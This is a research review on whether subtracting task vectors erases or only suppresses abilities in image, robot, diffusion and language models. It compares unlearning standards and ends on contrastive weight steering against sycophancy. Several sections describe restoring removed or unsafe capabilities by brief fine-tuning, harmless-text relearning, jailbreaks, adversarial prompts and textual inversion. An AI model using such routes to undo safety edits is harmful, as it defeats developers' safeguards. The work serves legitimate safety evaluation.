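Sommariva and colleagues tried to get the benefits of linearization without deploying a linearized model. Their method, DELTA, uses distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). It fine-tunes a linearized teacher and an ordinary student side by side, and penalizes differences between their last-layer features. At each step it scales both task vectors by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1 before comparing the features, so the student learns to respond to scaling as the teacher does. DELTA also applies a penalty of the form τᵀGτ to both models, with G estimated from ImageNet-21k, a large and varied collection of images. Each training step takes nearly four times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/32, but only the student is needed after training, and it runs at normal speed.

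The researchers allowed α up to 2 and also tested each part of the method alone. The scores give the target first and ImageNet second:

| Fine-tuning | Network edited | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 20.4 / 60.5 | 18.1 / 72.3 |
| Curvature penalty only | Ordinary | 16.8 / 62.4 | 19.0 / 74.9 |
| Distillation only | Ordinary | 14.2 / 61.1 | 13.2 / 72.9 |
| DELTA | Ordinary | 9.6 / 62.1 | 11.7 / 74.7 |
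| Linearized | Linearized | 9.3 / 60.5 | 7.1 / 72.1 |
| Linearized, τJp penalty | Linearized | 3.0 / 60.6 | 1.8 / 74.2 |
| Linearized, TAK penalty | Linearized | 2.8 / 61.5 | 3.2 / 73.6 |

With DELTA, negation lowered ViT-B/32's target accuracy to 9.6%, less than half the score with ordinary fine-tuning, and preserved more ImageNet accuracy. This is the best evidence that the advantage of linearized models can carry over to an ordinary network. On a larger set of fourteen tasks, average target accuracy for ViT-B/32 after negation was 30.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 19.9% with linearized fine-tuning and 19.1% with DELTA.

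The two parts of DELTA, distillation and a curvature penalty, have roughly the effects that the kernel account would suggest. Sommariva and colleagues found that distillation contributed most to making the student's outputs linear in its weights and to lowering target accuracy. The curvature penalty contributed most to confining the changes to the task's own inputs, and it gave the highest ImageNet scores. In ViT-L/14, however, the penalty alone did not lower target accuracy. ImageNet accuracy there was still about three points above the 95% floor, so the search may have reached its limit of α = 2 before ImageNet accuracy fell as far as allowed.

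ImageNet is again a favorable control because ImageNet-21k includes its classes. A control unrelated to ImageNet would better show whether the penalty protects abilities in general. Differences of a few points between papers also mean little here, because negation with the τJp penalty left ViT-B/32 at 3.0% in these experiments and at 6.7% in those of Yoshida and colleagues.

DELTA still forgets less than linearized models trained with either penalty. Sommariva and colleagues suggest that the linear regime retains some disentanglement that subtraction exploits better than addition does. A simpler explanation may be that training matches the student's outputs to the teacher's only at positive multiples of their task vectors, while negation moves the student to the other side of θ0. Including negative multiples during distillation would test this directly.

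## What it means to erase rather than suppress, and what the arithmetic implies

Subtracting the best task vectors for linearized models lowers average target accuracy to 2 or 3%. A model that scores this badly may have lost the ability or may only have stopped showing it, and telling which requires defining what it means to lose an ability. Researchers in machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, have used three definitions, called here the retraining, information and relearning standards.

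### The retraining standard

Let D be the training data, D_f the part to forget and A the training procedure. According to *Learning to Unlearn* (2026), an unlearning procedure U is exact if

P(U(D, D_f, A(D))) = P(A(D \ D_f))

Here D \ D_f is the data that remain, and P is a distribution over models, because random choices in training produce a different model each time. The unlearned model has to be indistinguishable from one retrained without D_f. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) also lists looser versions of this requirement. The loosest compares only the final outputs of the two models and guarantees nothing about their weights.

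Under this standard, the right accuracy after unlearning depends on what a model can learn from the remaining data, so it is not always the lowest possible. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, retrained small image networks without 100 pictures of one class. The networks misclassified only 15.3% of those pictures in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, because they had learned the class from its other pictures. When the researchers withheld the whole class, the error was 100%.

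Task negation fits this standard badly because it has no D_f, the set of data to forget. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the word "unlearning", requires this set to be precisely specified and does not count a change in outputs as unlearning. CLIP learned to read digits from unidentified pictures among its 400 million image-text pairs, and Ilharco and colleagues had no version of CLIP trained without those pictures for comparison. They computed τ from a different set of images, MNIST.

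The arithmetic meets the standard exactly in one case, when D_f is the fine-tuning data, because subtracting τ from the fine-tuned weights gives back the weights θ0, which were never trained on those data. The standard is also well defined for the robot policies, because one could train a comparison policy on the nine other skills.

### The information standard

Deleting the part of a classifier's last layer that produces the score for one class guarantees 100% error on that class. Retraining without the class gives the same error, but the deletion leaves every earlier layer as it was. Golatkar and colleagues therefore ask what someone could compute from the weights. They call any such computation a readout function, f. It might return the model's accuracy, its confidence or the result of further training. A procedure S that edits the weights w achieves forgetting for f if some other procedure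 S0, which doesn't depend on D_f, satisfies

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S0(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

where D_r is the retained data. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are the same. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence for any readout is at most the divergence between the distributions of the edited weights themselves. If the weights match, no readout can tell the two cases apart.

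Only additional information counts against the procedure. Anyone can guess that a forgotten photograph of a face shows two eyes, so that guess doesn't count. The definition is also more lenient than retraining, because S0 may alter the retrained model too. Setting every weight to the same constant satisfies the definition but makes the model useless.

The definition is also strict because, as Golatkar and colleagues concede, it guards against an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and has unlimited computing power. A model could therefore fail it even if nobody could extract the information in practice.

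### The relearning standard

Golatkar and colleagues also count how many passes through the forgotten data the edited model needs before its loss falls to a fixed threshold, and compare that with the count for a model that never saw the data. If the edited model needs far fewer passes, some of what it had learned is probably still in the weights. This report's definitions of suppression and erasure follow this standard.

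The comparison model is essential because a capable network can learn a task from scratch, so recovery alone is not evidence of suppression. Even a ViT-B/32 with random weights reached 48.5% on average when fine-tuned on the eight image tasks.

Relearning time is a readout function, so a model that meets the information standard must take as long to relearn as some model that never saw the data. A model that meets the retraining standard also meets the information standard. A model that fails the relearning standard against every model that never saw the data therefore fails the other two standards as well. Passing one relearning test proves much less, because someone might restore the ability faster with different data, a different learning rate or another method.

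### Adding the vector back

The simplest argument that negation only suppresses an ability has three premises:

1. Adding ατ to the edited weights gives back θ0, up to rounding.
2. The model with weights θ0 has the ability.
3. If a single addition can restore an ability, the edit did not erase it.

The first premise is arithmetic, and the second holds whenever there was something to remove. The third is too broad, because any edit is reversible in this sense, even one that sets every weight to zero, which adding θ0 would undo. In that case, the information is in the stored vector, and the edited model has none of it. The same objection applies to encryption, where anyone with the key can recover a file, but destroying the key can make the file practically unrecoverable.

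Unlike a decryption key, ατ does not have to be exactly right. Performance changes gradually as the weights move, so a vector close to ατ should restore most of the ability, and anyone with examples of the task can produce one by fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors saved after a few hundred of the 2,000 fine-tuning steps on MNIST and EuroSAT gave nearly their full benefit. They also fine-tuned five models on each task with different random seeds and added one vector from each task in all 25 combinations. The choice of seeds had little effect on accuracy. Both results, however, concern vectors computed from θ0 and added to it. Someone who has only the edited model must start fine-tuning from θ0 − ατ, and someone who has θ0 doesn't need a key.

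The examples may not even need to come from the task. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested other unlearning methods and reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmless text with similar syntax brought forgotten keywords back.

This reply saves the argument by changing the test for suppression. Fine-tuning can also teach the task to a model that never had the ability, so making a new task vector by fine-tuning shows that the behavior was suppressed only if it takes much less training than learning the task from scratch. The reversibility of subtraction doesn't show whether the model meets this relearning standard.

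Reversibility matters more under the information standard. Suppose a developer subtracts the same vector c from the weights of every model that training might have produced. This shifts the distribution of weights without changing its shape. If some S0 matched the edited models, then S0 followed by adding c would match the unedited ones, so the edit brings the models no closer to forgetting.

In practice τ is not fixed, because fine-tuning from a different θ0 gives a different τ. For a quadratic fine-tuning loss one can work out the effect. Golatkar and colleagues use the standard solution for gradient descent with very small steps. If the loss has its minimum at w* and Hessian A, training for time t with learning rate η shrinks the distance to the minimum from θ0 − w* to e^(−ηAt)(θ0 − w*). The task vector is the difference between these two positions, and subtracting it gives

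θ0 − ατ − w* = [I + α(I − e^(−ηAt))](θ0 − w*)

Every eigenvalue of the matrix in square brackets is at least 1, so the matrix has an inverse, and someone who knows the fine-tuning loss and settings can compute θ0 from the edited weights alone. After long fine-tuning, negation multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 + α in every direction where the loss curves. *Adding* the full task vector moves every starting point to the same place in those directions, which destroys the differences between them.

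In this quadratic setting, negation fails the information standard whenever the original weights did, and it also fails the retraining standard. This conclusion depends on the attacker being able to reconstruct the fine-tuning, and it does not include an estimate of the effort involved.

### Features that stay fixed

A more specific argument comes from the linearized model. Its gradients at θ0 act as fixed features of the input, and the weight change v determines how the model combines them. Negation changes v from zero to −ατ but leaves the pre-trained features unchanged, so the kernel similarity between any two inputs also stays the same.

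For squared loss, this gives the cost of relearning. Let y be the list of correct outputs on the fine-tuning data and r = y − f0 the errors of the pre-trained model. If τ fits the data exactly, adding it changes the outputs by r, so subtracting ατ changes them by −αr. The remaining error is

y − (f0 − αr) = (1 + α)r

Negation at α = 1 doubles every error. Now fine-tune the negated model on the same data by gradient descent with step size η. Each step multiplies the part of the error along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. That part is back to its original size after n steps, where

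(1 + α)(1 − ηλ)ⁿ = 1

and for small ηλ this gives

n ≈ ln(1 + α)/(ηλ)

With α = 1 and ηλ = 0.01, undoing the negation takes 69 steps. Fine-tuning the original model until this part of the error fell to 1% of its initial value took 458 steps. If ηλ is ten times smaller, both take about ten times as many steps, so the ratio stays about the same.

These figures show that recovery takes little training compared with fine-tuning. Showing suppression also requires comparing the negated model with one that never had the ability. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the pre-trained model gives 0.8. The last column shows how many steps each model needs to reduce its error to 0.2, with ηλ again at 0.01.

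| Model | Output | Error | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Negated, α = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 69 |
| Never had the ability | 0.0 | 1.0 | 160 |
| Negated, α = 9 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 229 |

At α = 1, the negated model recovers in less than half the time the untaught model needs to learn. This assumes the untaught model has equally good features. If its eigenvalue were ten times smaller, it would need about 1,600 steps.

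In the last row, the model negated at α = 9 takes longer to recover than the untaught model takes to learn, even though its features are intact. If the outputs for targets of −1 are the mirror image, reversing the sign of every output gives the right answers without training. In a relearning test, slow recovery by gradient descent can therefore reflect how far an edit pushed the outputs, even when the edit removed nothing.

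CLIP's fine-tuning used a classification loss, for which the logarithmic formula does not hold. Take a linearized model with two classes and train it on a single photograph. Each step raises the margin m by about ηλ/(1 + eᵐ), where λ is now the squared length of the margin's gradient. Raising the margin from a to b therefore takes about

(b − a + eᵇ − eᵃ)/(ηλ)

steps. For the earlier photograph, whose margin fine-tuning raised from 0.5 to 3.5, that comes to 34.5/(ηλ). Negation at α = 1 lowers the margin to −2.5, and the way back to 0.5 takes 4.6/(ηλ), about 13% as long. Large errors shrink more slowly here than with squared loss, because the pull on a badly misclassified image levels off. But recovery is still much cheaper than the original fine-tuning, most of which went into widening a margin that was already positive.

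Ordinary networks may not behave this way, because their gradients change as the weights move. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed that CLIP leaves the linear regime during fine-tuning. The relevant eigenvalue is the one at θ0 − ατ, which could be much smaller than the one at θ0 if the edit has damaged the features.

Other unlearning methods show some evidence of such a change. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) evaluated language models along the straight line from their original weights to their unlearned weights. The models stayed close to the original for much of the way before strong forgetting set in. On one benchmark, word-for-word recall fell first and knowledge of the content later, a pattern the paper calls "first suppress, then unlearn". If negation behaves similarly, a large α might damage knowledge that a small α leaves intact.

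In a linearized model, the derivation supports the view that subtracting the task vector suppresses the behavior rather than erasing it, by the relearning standard, provided the comparison model starts with larger errors or has worse features. This may not be the case, because a CLIP trained without digits might still have learned good features for curves and strokes from other pictures, and it would then learn digits quickly too. For an ordinary network, the derivation only predicts suppression, and confirming it would take a relearning experiment.

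### Accuracy below chance

Accuracy clearly below chance suggests that the model still uses some information about the right answer.

The correct threshold is lower than uniform guessing. Suppose a model picks class k with probability q_k whatever the image shows, and class k makes up a share p_k of the test set. Its expected accuracy is

Σ q_k p_k

which is smallest when the model always names the rarest class. Accuracy shows that the answers depend on the image only if it falls clearly below the rarest class's share.

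The largest model's result on MNIST meets this test. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017) reports between 980 and 1,135 test images for each digit from 0 to 4. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) gives the shares of all ten digits, and the rarest, 5, makes up about 9% of the 10,000 images. A model that always answered "five" would therefore get about 900 right. The negated ViT-L/14 got about 269 right (2.69%), which is more than twenty standard errors below 900.

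SVHN does not meet this condition. By the same class shares, the digits 8 and 9 each make up about 6% of the 26,032 test images. Allowing for rounding, a model that always answered with one of those digits would score between 5.5% and 6.5%, and the negated ViT-L/14 scored 6.71%. Gradient ascent left ViT-B/32 at 6.38%, as expected from a model that gives the same rare digit for every image. EuroSAT's 7.33% would need a similar check against its own class counts. In the smaller models, negation left MNIST accuracy at 9.55% and 16.7%, so the argument has one clear case.

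Even there, the score alone guarantees very little information about the true digit. If the ten digits are equally common, identifying one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 2.69% implies that the model's answers carry at least 0.06 bits of this information, compared with at least 1.8 bits at the pre-trained accuracy of 76.4%. The full list of logits could carry far more. If the right digit always had the lowest logit, picking that digit would classify every image correctly. Ilharco and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show where the right digit ranked.

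The information also need not be knowledge that the original model had. A model might be able to sort digit images by shape without having learned which name goes with which shape. If it matched the ten groups to the ten names at random, there would be about a 37% chance that every name was wrong, which would make its accuracy zero. The retained data could have taught it to tell shapes apart, so this ability would not count against it under the information standard.

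The vector τ is a second source of information. It carries knowledge of digits from the MNIST training images, and subtraction adds that knowledge to the weights with its sign reversed. Even if the original model could barely read digits, subtracting τ could therefore push nearly every margin below zero, and the edited model would score far below chance.

The 2.69% score counts against negation under the retraining standard. A CLIP trained without digits would probably score near chance on MNIST, since it would have no reason to avoid the right answer. Golatkar and colleagues' retrained networks did get every picture of a withheld class wrong, but they had never been given an example with that class as the answer. A model can miss every picture of one class by never using its label, but avoiding the right label across all ten digits requires information from the image. An unusually low score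 can also reveal what the developer tried to remove. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect and observed it after training on random labels, which left the network's confidence on the forgotten images near chance, unlike a retrained network's.

Below-chance accuracy does not by itself show whether a behavior has been erased under the relearning standard. A model that ranks the right digit last might recover quickly, because its features still separate the digits and training only has to reverse how it combines them, or slowly, because nearly every margin starts out negative.

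## Tests of what a model still holds after subtraction

In a linearized model, a negated ability should return after little training. Checking whether this holds in an ordinary network requires a relearning test, which Wang and colleagues ran on a robot policy. They subtracted the task vector for opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, then fine-tuned the edited policy on that skill again. After 250 steps, it opened the drawer in 17 of 20 attempts. A model that had never seen the skill before fine-tuning failed all 20 after the same number of steps.

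### What the robot test compares

The full results, in percent of 20 attempts, were:

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated policy | 0 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Never trained on the skill | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Unedited policy | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 95 |

The gap at 250 steps is far too large to be chance, since the 95% intervals are 64–95% and 0–16%. The gap is gone by 500 steps. The later differences are probably noise, because even the unedited policy dropped to 85% at one point.

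The measurements are too far apart to show how much faster the negated policy was. It reached 85% within the first 250 steps, and the comparison model caught up within the next 250, so the true ratio could be close to 1 or in the hundreds. Suppression, as defined here, requires recovery to take *far* less training than learning the skill anew, so a few measurements between 0 and 250 steps would have been more useful than the ones at 1,000 and 2,000.

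The choice of comparison model is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues used the shared weights from which they had trained all their single-skill experts. This model had never seen the drawer task, but it had not learned the other nine skills either. Its action head, the part of the network that turns internal features into arm movements, apparently started from untrained values too. The negated policy, however, could still do much of what it had learned, succeeding in 73.9% of attempts at the other nine skills in a separate test of the drawer edit at α = 0.75.

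The experiment doesn't rule out that subtraction erased the drawer skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 250 steps to learn to control the arm at all and another 100 to learn to open the drawer. The comparison model would then need 350 steps, while a policy that could already control the arm but had no drawer skill would need 100. If the negated policy also needed 100, subtraction would have erased the drawer skill completely, yet the results at 250 and 500 steps could look just like those in the table.

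Wang and colleagues already have a fairer comparison model, a policy they retrained for another experiment on every skill except the drawer. It failed all 20 attempts at the drawer and succeeded in 95.6% of attempts at the other nine skills, but they did not include it in the relearning test. It might well learn the missing skill quickly, because one of its nine skills is to open the *top* drawer and put a bowl inside. If it also reached 85% within 250 steps, most of the evidence for suppression would disappear. If it were still at 0%, the case for suppression would be strong, especially because the negated policy has collateral damage to repair and the retrained one does not.

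I therefore take the result as good evidence that the skill is easy to restore, but much weaker evidence that it was still in the weights. A developer who wants the skill to stay gone has reason to worry either way. Wang and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with masking, and they point out that it covers one skill and one training run.

### Features inside edited models

The same researchers used centered kernel alignment to compare the internal features of the negated and unedited policies on inputs from the drawer task. This similarity score is 1 when two sets of features differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. The score averaged 0.89 across the layers and never fell below 0.84. This fits the idea that negation leaves features mostly intact and changes how the model uses them.

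The 0.89 figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, though. The subtracted vector is only about 4% as long as the policy's weights, and much of what the features encode, such as the position of the arm and the furniture, matters for every skill. Subtracting a random vector of the same length might also have given 0.89, and so might retraining the policy without the drawer. Wang and colleagues report neither baseline and treat the figure as suggestive.

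The researchers also checked whether the edit had only disconnected the skill from one instruction. The unedited policy followed three rewordings of the drawer instruction in 80 to 95% of attempts, while the negated policy failed every time. So the edit affects more than the original wording. They did not search for wordings that might still trigger the skill.

Finally, they added the vector back, which restored every weight exactly at 32-bit precision. At the 16-bit precision used to run the policy, about 8.5% of the weights were off, by at most 0.001. Restoring the weights confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence of suppression.

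A more direct test would check whether the edited model's features still separate the target's classes. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) examined this in image classifiers after several kinds of unlearning. In its toy examples, images of the forgotten class still clustered together in the features, although the classifier no longer gave any image that label. A failed attempt to recover the class is weak evidence of erasure. The paper warns that a classifier can pass a relearning test that uses a few images and one round of training, but a method built around the cluster can still bring the class back.

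But a cluster is also weak evidence of suppression, since a CLIP model that had never seen a digit would probably still group handwritten sevens by shape. Any probe of a negated CLIP model would need to be compared with the same probe on a model trained without the target task. For digits, training that model would mean filtering them out of 400 million image-text pairs and repeating the pre-training, which may be why the published evidence is mostly about accuracy.

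### Task negation in language-model benchmarks

Researchers studying unlearning in language models sometimes use task negation as a baseline. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to fine-tune the model on the text to be forgotten until it overfits and then subtract the whole task vector (α = 1).

Negation is difficult here because the model has normally seen the text already and may know parts of it almost by heart. Those parts contribute little to fine-tuning, so the task vector will mostly reflect the passages the model knew least well, which least need removing. Training until the model overfits makes the vector longer but doesn't necessarily point it at the memorized passages. A fixed α also gives only one point on the trade-off between forgetting and collateral damage, so a poor score could just mean that α was wrong for that model.

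*MUSE* (2024), one of the main benchmarks, tests whether a model repeats the forgotten text, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether its behavior reveals that the text was once in its training data, which is called privacy leakage. The leakage test compares the model's loss on the forgotten text with its loss on similar text it was not trained on. Unlearning can fail this test by raising the loss too little, or so much that the forgotten text stands out as abnormally unlikely.

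Negation seems prone to the second kind of failure. It left the largest CLIP model well below chance on handwritten digits, and a language model moved too far along −τ should assign the forgotten text a lower probability than text it was never trained on. According to *GROM* (2026), two other methods, negative preference optimization (NPO) and gradient difference, both had leakage scores above 100 on MUSE's news articles, where a retrained model scores 0. Gradient difference raises the loss on the text to forget while lowering it on the text to keep. NPO is a gentler form of gradient ascent, whose updates shrink as the forgotten text becomes unlikely. The *GROM* method, which involves no iterative fine-tuning, scored −3.80, so a large deviation is not inevitable.

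These tests don't change the model's weights, so a negated model could do well on all of them and still relearn the text in a few training steps. Published relearning tests of negated language models are hard to find, and almost all the evidence on how easily language models recover what was removed comes from other kinds of edit.

### Recovery after other unlearning methods

Doubts about language-model unlearning were well established in 2024. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* summarizes two of the early papers. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues found that forgotten information leaked when they rephrased the questions, translated them or added prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. A little fine-tuning on the forgotten data also quickly restored it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024),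 Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in a general-knowledge test, then reversed the unlearning by fine-tuning the model on unrelated subjects, such as chemistry. As *Rethinking Benign Relearning* summarizes them, neither result involves task vectors.

The second finding better distinguishes suppression from erasure. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material may teach it again, but fine-tuning on chemistry questions doesn't teach the model about business. If the business answers return, at least some of what produced them must have survived in the weights.

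*Rethinking Benign Relearning* makes this argument much more rigorous by using invented facts. Its main experiments use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. The researchers started with a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on all 200 authors, and trained it to unlearn ten of them. They tried gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which trains the model's outputs to diverge from the original model's on the data to be forgotten and to match them elsewhere. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on harmless questions and counted how often it gave the full name of a forgotten author.

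Some of the harmless questions asked about the forgotten authors but not for their names, for instance where one of them was born. The rest asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the forgotten questions. The researchers measured how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The last column of the table shows the results after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent.

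| Fine-tuning questions | Similarity to forgotten questions | Forgotten names after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the forgotten authors | 0.23 | None, even after many steps |
| Names of other authors | 0.45 | Returned after a few steps |

A model can't infer an invented author's name from questions about other authors, so when the names come back after training on those questions, the unlearned model must still have held them. This test needs no comparison model, which makes it cleaner than the one on the robot policy. The first kind of question restored less, even though it gives away the forgotten names, at least in the paper's example.

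The pattern held for all three methods. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest and was also the easiest to reverse. The researchers found that, in the unlearned model, similarly worded questions had gradients close to those of the forgotten questions, so training on them moved the weights much as training on the forgotten questions would have. The kernel account would predict this.

The paper also corrects an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which had concluded that fine-tuning restores more forgotten knowledge when its subject is closer to the forgotten one. BLUR trained for one pass through each dataset, and the datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with gradient ascent and NPO, gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score along the way. In one test, meaningless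 "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about Harry Potter did. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score at a single step can easily miss the peak. The robot results may miss it too, because they come from four points on a curve.

The names were not always easy to recover. Longer unlearning suppressed them more thoroughly, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent, one of the two kinds of harmless question restored none of them. Rewriting the text to be forgotten in many different sentence structures before unlearning also made the names much harder to bring back. An edit's fragility therefore depends partly on the examples used to make it. It is an open question whether varying the examples used to compute a task vector in the same way would also help.

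It is unclear how far these results apply to negation. Gradient ascent is the most similar method, but over many steps it usually changes the model more than negation does, so negation might be at least as easy to reverse. That guess is based on the size of the edits, and their direction could matter more. NPO and SCRUB are less similar because they keep adjusting the weights in response to the model's behavior, whereas negation changes the weights once, in a fixed direction.

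What is being forgotten also differs. A name is either in the weights or it isn't, and unrelated data can't teach it. A skill such as reading digits or opening drawers shares parts with other skills, so harmless training could teach those parts again. A version of this test for the robot policy would fine-tune it only on the nine other skills and check whether the drawer skill returned. If it did, practice with the top drawer might have taught it, so we would again need the retrained policy for comparison.

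### Image generators and unexpected prompts

The best evidence for negation comes from models that generate images from text. Several methods can stop such a model from drawing a concept when the prompt names it, but an unusual prompt often brings the concept back. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, argue that this happens because most methods tie the edit to the concept's name. To avoid tying the edit to a name, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures of the concept with an empty caption, and then subtracted the resulting task vector.

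The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model small enough to search thoroughly. It drew handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers, and they wanted it to stop drawing zeros. They tested every prompt on a grid; with six values per number, the grid would contain 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, prompts. With five values per number, they found prompts that made a conventionally fine-tuned model draw a zero with very high probability. The model with the task vector subtracted was much less likely to draw a zero at every grid size they tried.

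In Stable Diffusion, the result depended on α. At moderate values, the model no longer drew Van Gogh's style when asked for it by name, but an optimized input could still recover the style. Larger values blocked this too, but damaged unrelated concepts. A set of adversarial prompts from earlier research got past seven other methods but not negation. The choice of α therefore determines how hard the concept is to recover, and anyone who chooses it by testing only the concept's name will pick a value too low to block optimized inputs.

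Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran a wider set of tests on negation and six other methods in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They removed ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion, and used a classifier to check how often the concept appeared. In the table below, UCE is a direct edit to the weights that connect text to image, and STEREO combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning. Textual inversion means searching for an artificial "word" that makes the model draw the concept, without changing any weights. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 image-generation steps and the edited model ran the rest. All scores are percentages, and lower is better except in the last row.

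| Test | Negation | Gradient ascent | STEREO | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name as prompt | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Textual inversion | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial prompt | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 26.8 |
| Extra noise while drawing | 11.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 21.9 |
| Completion of a partial image | 6.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 62.1 |
| Unrelated concepts | 60.4 | 52.2 | 52.8 | 75.0 |

All four methods look nearly perfect when tested only with prompts that name the erased concept. Textual inversion brings the concept back in 71.2% of images after UCE but only 6.2% after negation. Gradient ascent resists recovery even better, but it does more harm to unrelated concepts. The methods that best resist recovery generally do the most damage elsewhere, so some of negation's robustness may come simply from a stronger edit.

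Negation did less well when the model had to fill in a missing part of a picture. The edited model could still complete a recognizable *Starry Night*. The classifier found the concept in 66.8% of completed pictures, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model, but this figure means little because the classifier was also given the part that was never hidden. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%. Lu and colleagues also scored how closely the filled-in part alone matched the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, negation 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. Something of the concept seems to have survived negation, although a good image model might be able to continue Van Gogh's brushstrokes from the visible part alone.

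This test also lacks a comparison with a model that was never trained on the concept. Textual inversion was designed to teach a model concepts supplied by the user, so it might have some success even on that model, which could score higher than 6.2%. If so, the edited model would be avoiding the concept, much as the negated CLIP avoids the right digit, rather than behaving as if it had never learned it. Pham and colleagues don't aim for a model that never learned the concept anyway. They note that a model never trained on unsafe images might still be able to produce them by combining other things it has learned.

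### Why a model can resist prompts and still relearn quickly

Strong resistance to prompts is consistent with the robot policy's quick recovery. A prompt search varies the input and keeps the weights fixed, while a relearning test changes the weights, so an edit can do well on one and badly on the other.

In this invented example, a model draws a concept when its score for the prompt p is positive. To first order, subtracting the task vector changes that score from f0(p) to f0(p) − αc(p). If c(p) is large only for prompts close to the concept's name, a search can find another prompt where the score is still high. Fine-tuning with an empty caption should make c(p) large for almost every prompt.

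| Prompt | Unedited | Edit tied to the name | Negation | Negation, two-thirds undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Indirect description | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Artificial word | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

Negation lowers every score by 3, so no prompt in the table produces the concept. Because the drop is the same for every prompt, a single change to the weights that undoes two-thirds of the edit brings the concept back for all three. A uniform edit is hard to bypass by changing the prompt, but it may be especially easy to reverse by changing the weights.

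After unlearning by gradient ascent, a model can resist attempts to elicit the forgotten material and still recover it with brief fine-tuning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a 6-billion-weight language model, Yi-6B, that scored 78.90 on the material to be forgotten before unlearning. Afterwards, adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and reducing the numerical precision of the weights all failed to bring the score above 0.03. Brief fine-tuning brought it back to 78.21.

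Lu and colleagues did not include fine-tuning among their tests, so their results don't show how fast a negated image generator would relearn a concept. The Yi-6B result is a reason not to assume that relearning would be slow.

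## Subtracting weights to remove unsafe behavior

Task negation made GPT-2 Large produce far fewer toxic texts, but toxicity was a weak behavior in that model. Negation may work less well on strong unwanted behaviors, such as the tendency of chat models to agree with users even when they are wrong (sycophancy).

### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use a second fine-tuning run. They train one copy of the model towards a behavior and another towards its opposite, which gives weights θ+ and θ− and task vectors τ+ and τ−. They then take the difference:

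w = τ+ − τ− = θ+ − θ−

Adding w strengthens the behavior, and subtracting it weakens the behavior:

θ0 − αw = θ0 − ατ+ + ατ−

Contrastive weight steering subtracts one task vector and adds another. The researchers designed it for cases where developers can only judge a model's answers on a narrow set of simple questions. They have the model answer such questions under an instruction that asks for the trait or its opposite. They then delete the instruction and fine-tune copies of the model on the answers with LoRA, so the copies learn to behave that way without being told.

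The two runs have a lot in common. Both copies train on answers of the same length and format to the same kind of question, and both may get slightly worse at something unrelated. Let s be the change they share, and d+ and d− the rest. Then

τ+ = s + d+

τ− = s + d−

w = d+ − d−

The shared change cancels, and the developer doesn't need to know what it was. Plain negation would subtract s along with the behavior.

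For the first step of training on a single word, the cancellation is exact. Let z₊ be the logit of the sycophantic word, z₋ the logit of the honest one, and p_k the probability of word k. With learning rate η,

τ+ = η(∇z₊ − Σ p_k∇z_k)

τ− = η(∇z₋ − Σ p_k∇z_k)

w = η(∇z₊ − ∇z₋)

The sums are identical, so the difference contains only the direction that raises one word relative to the other.

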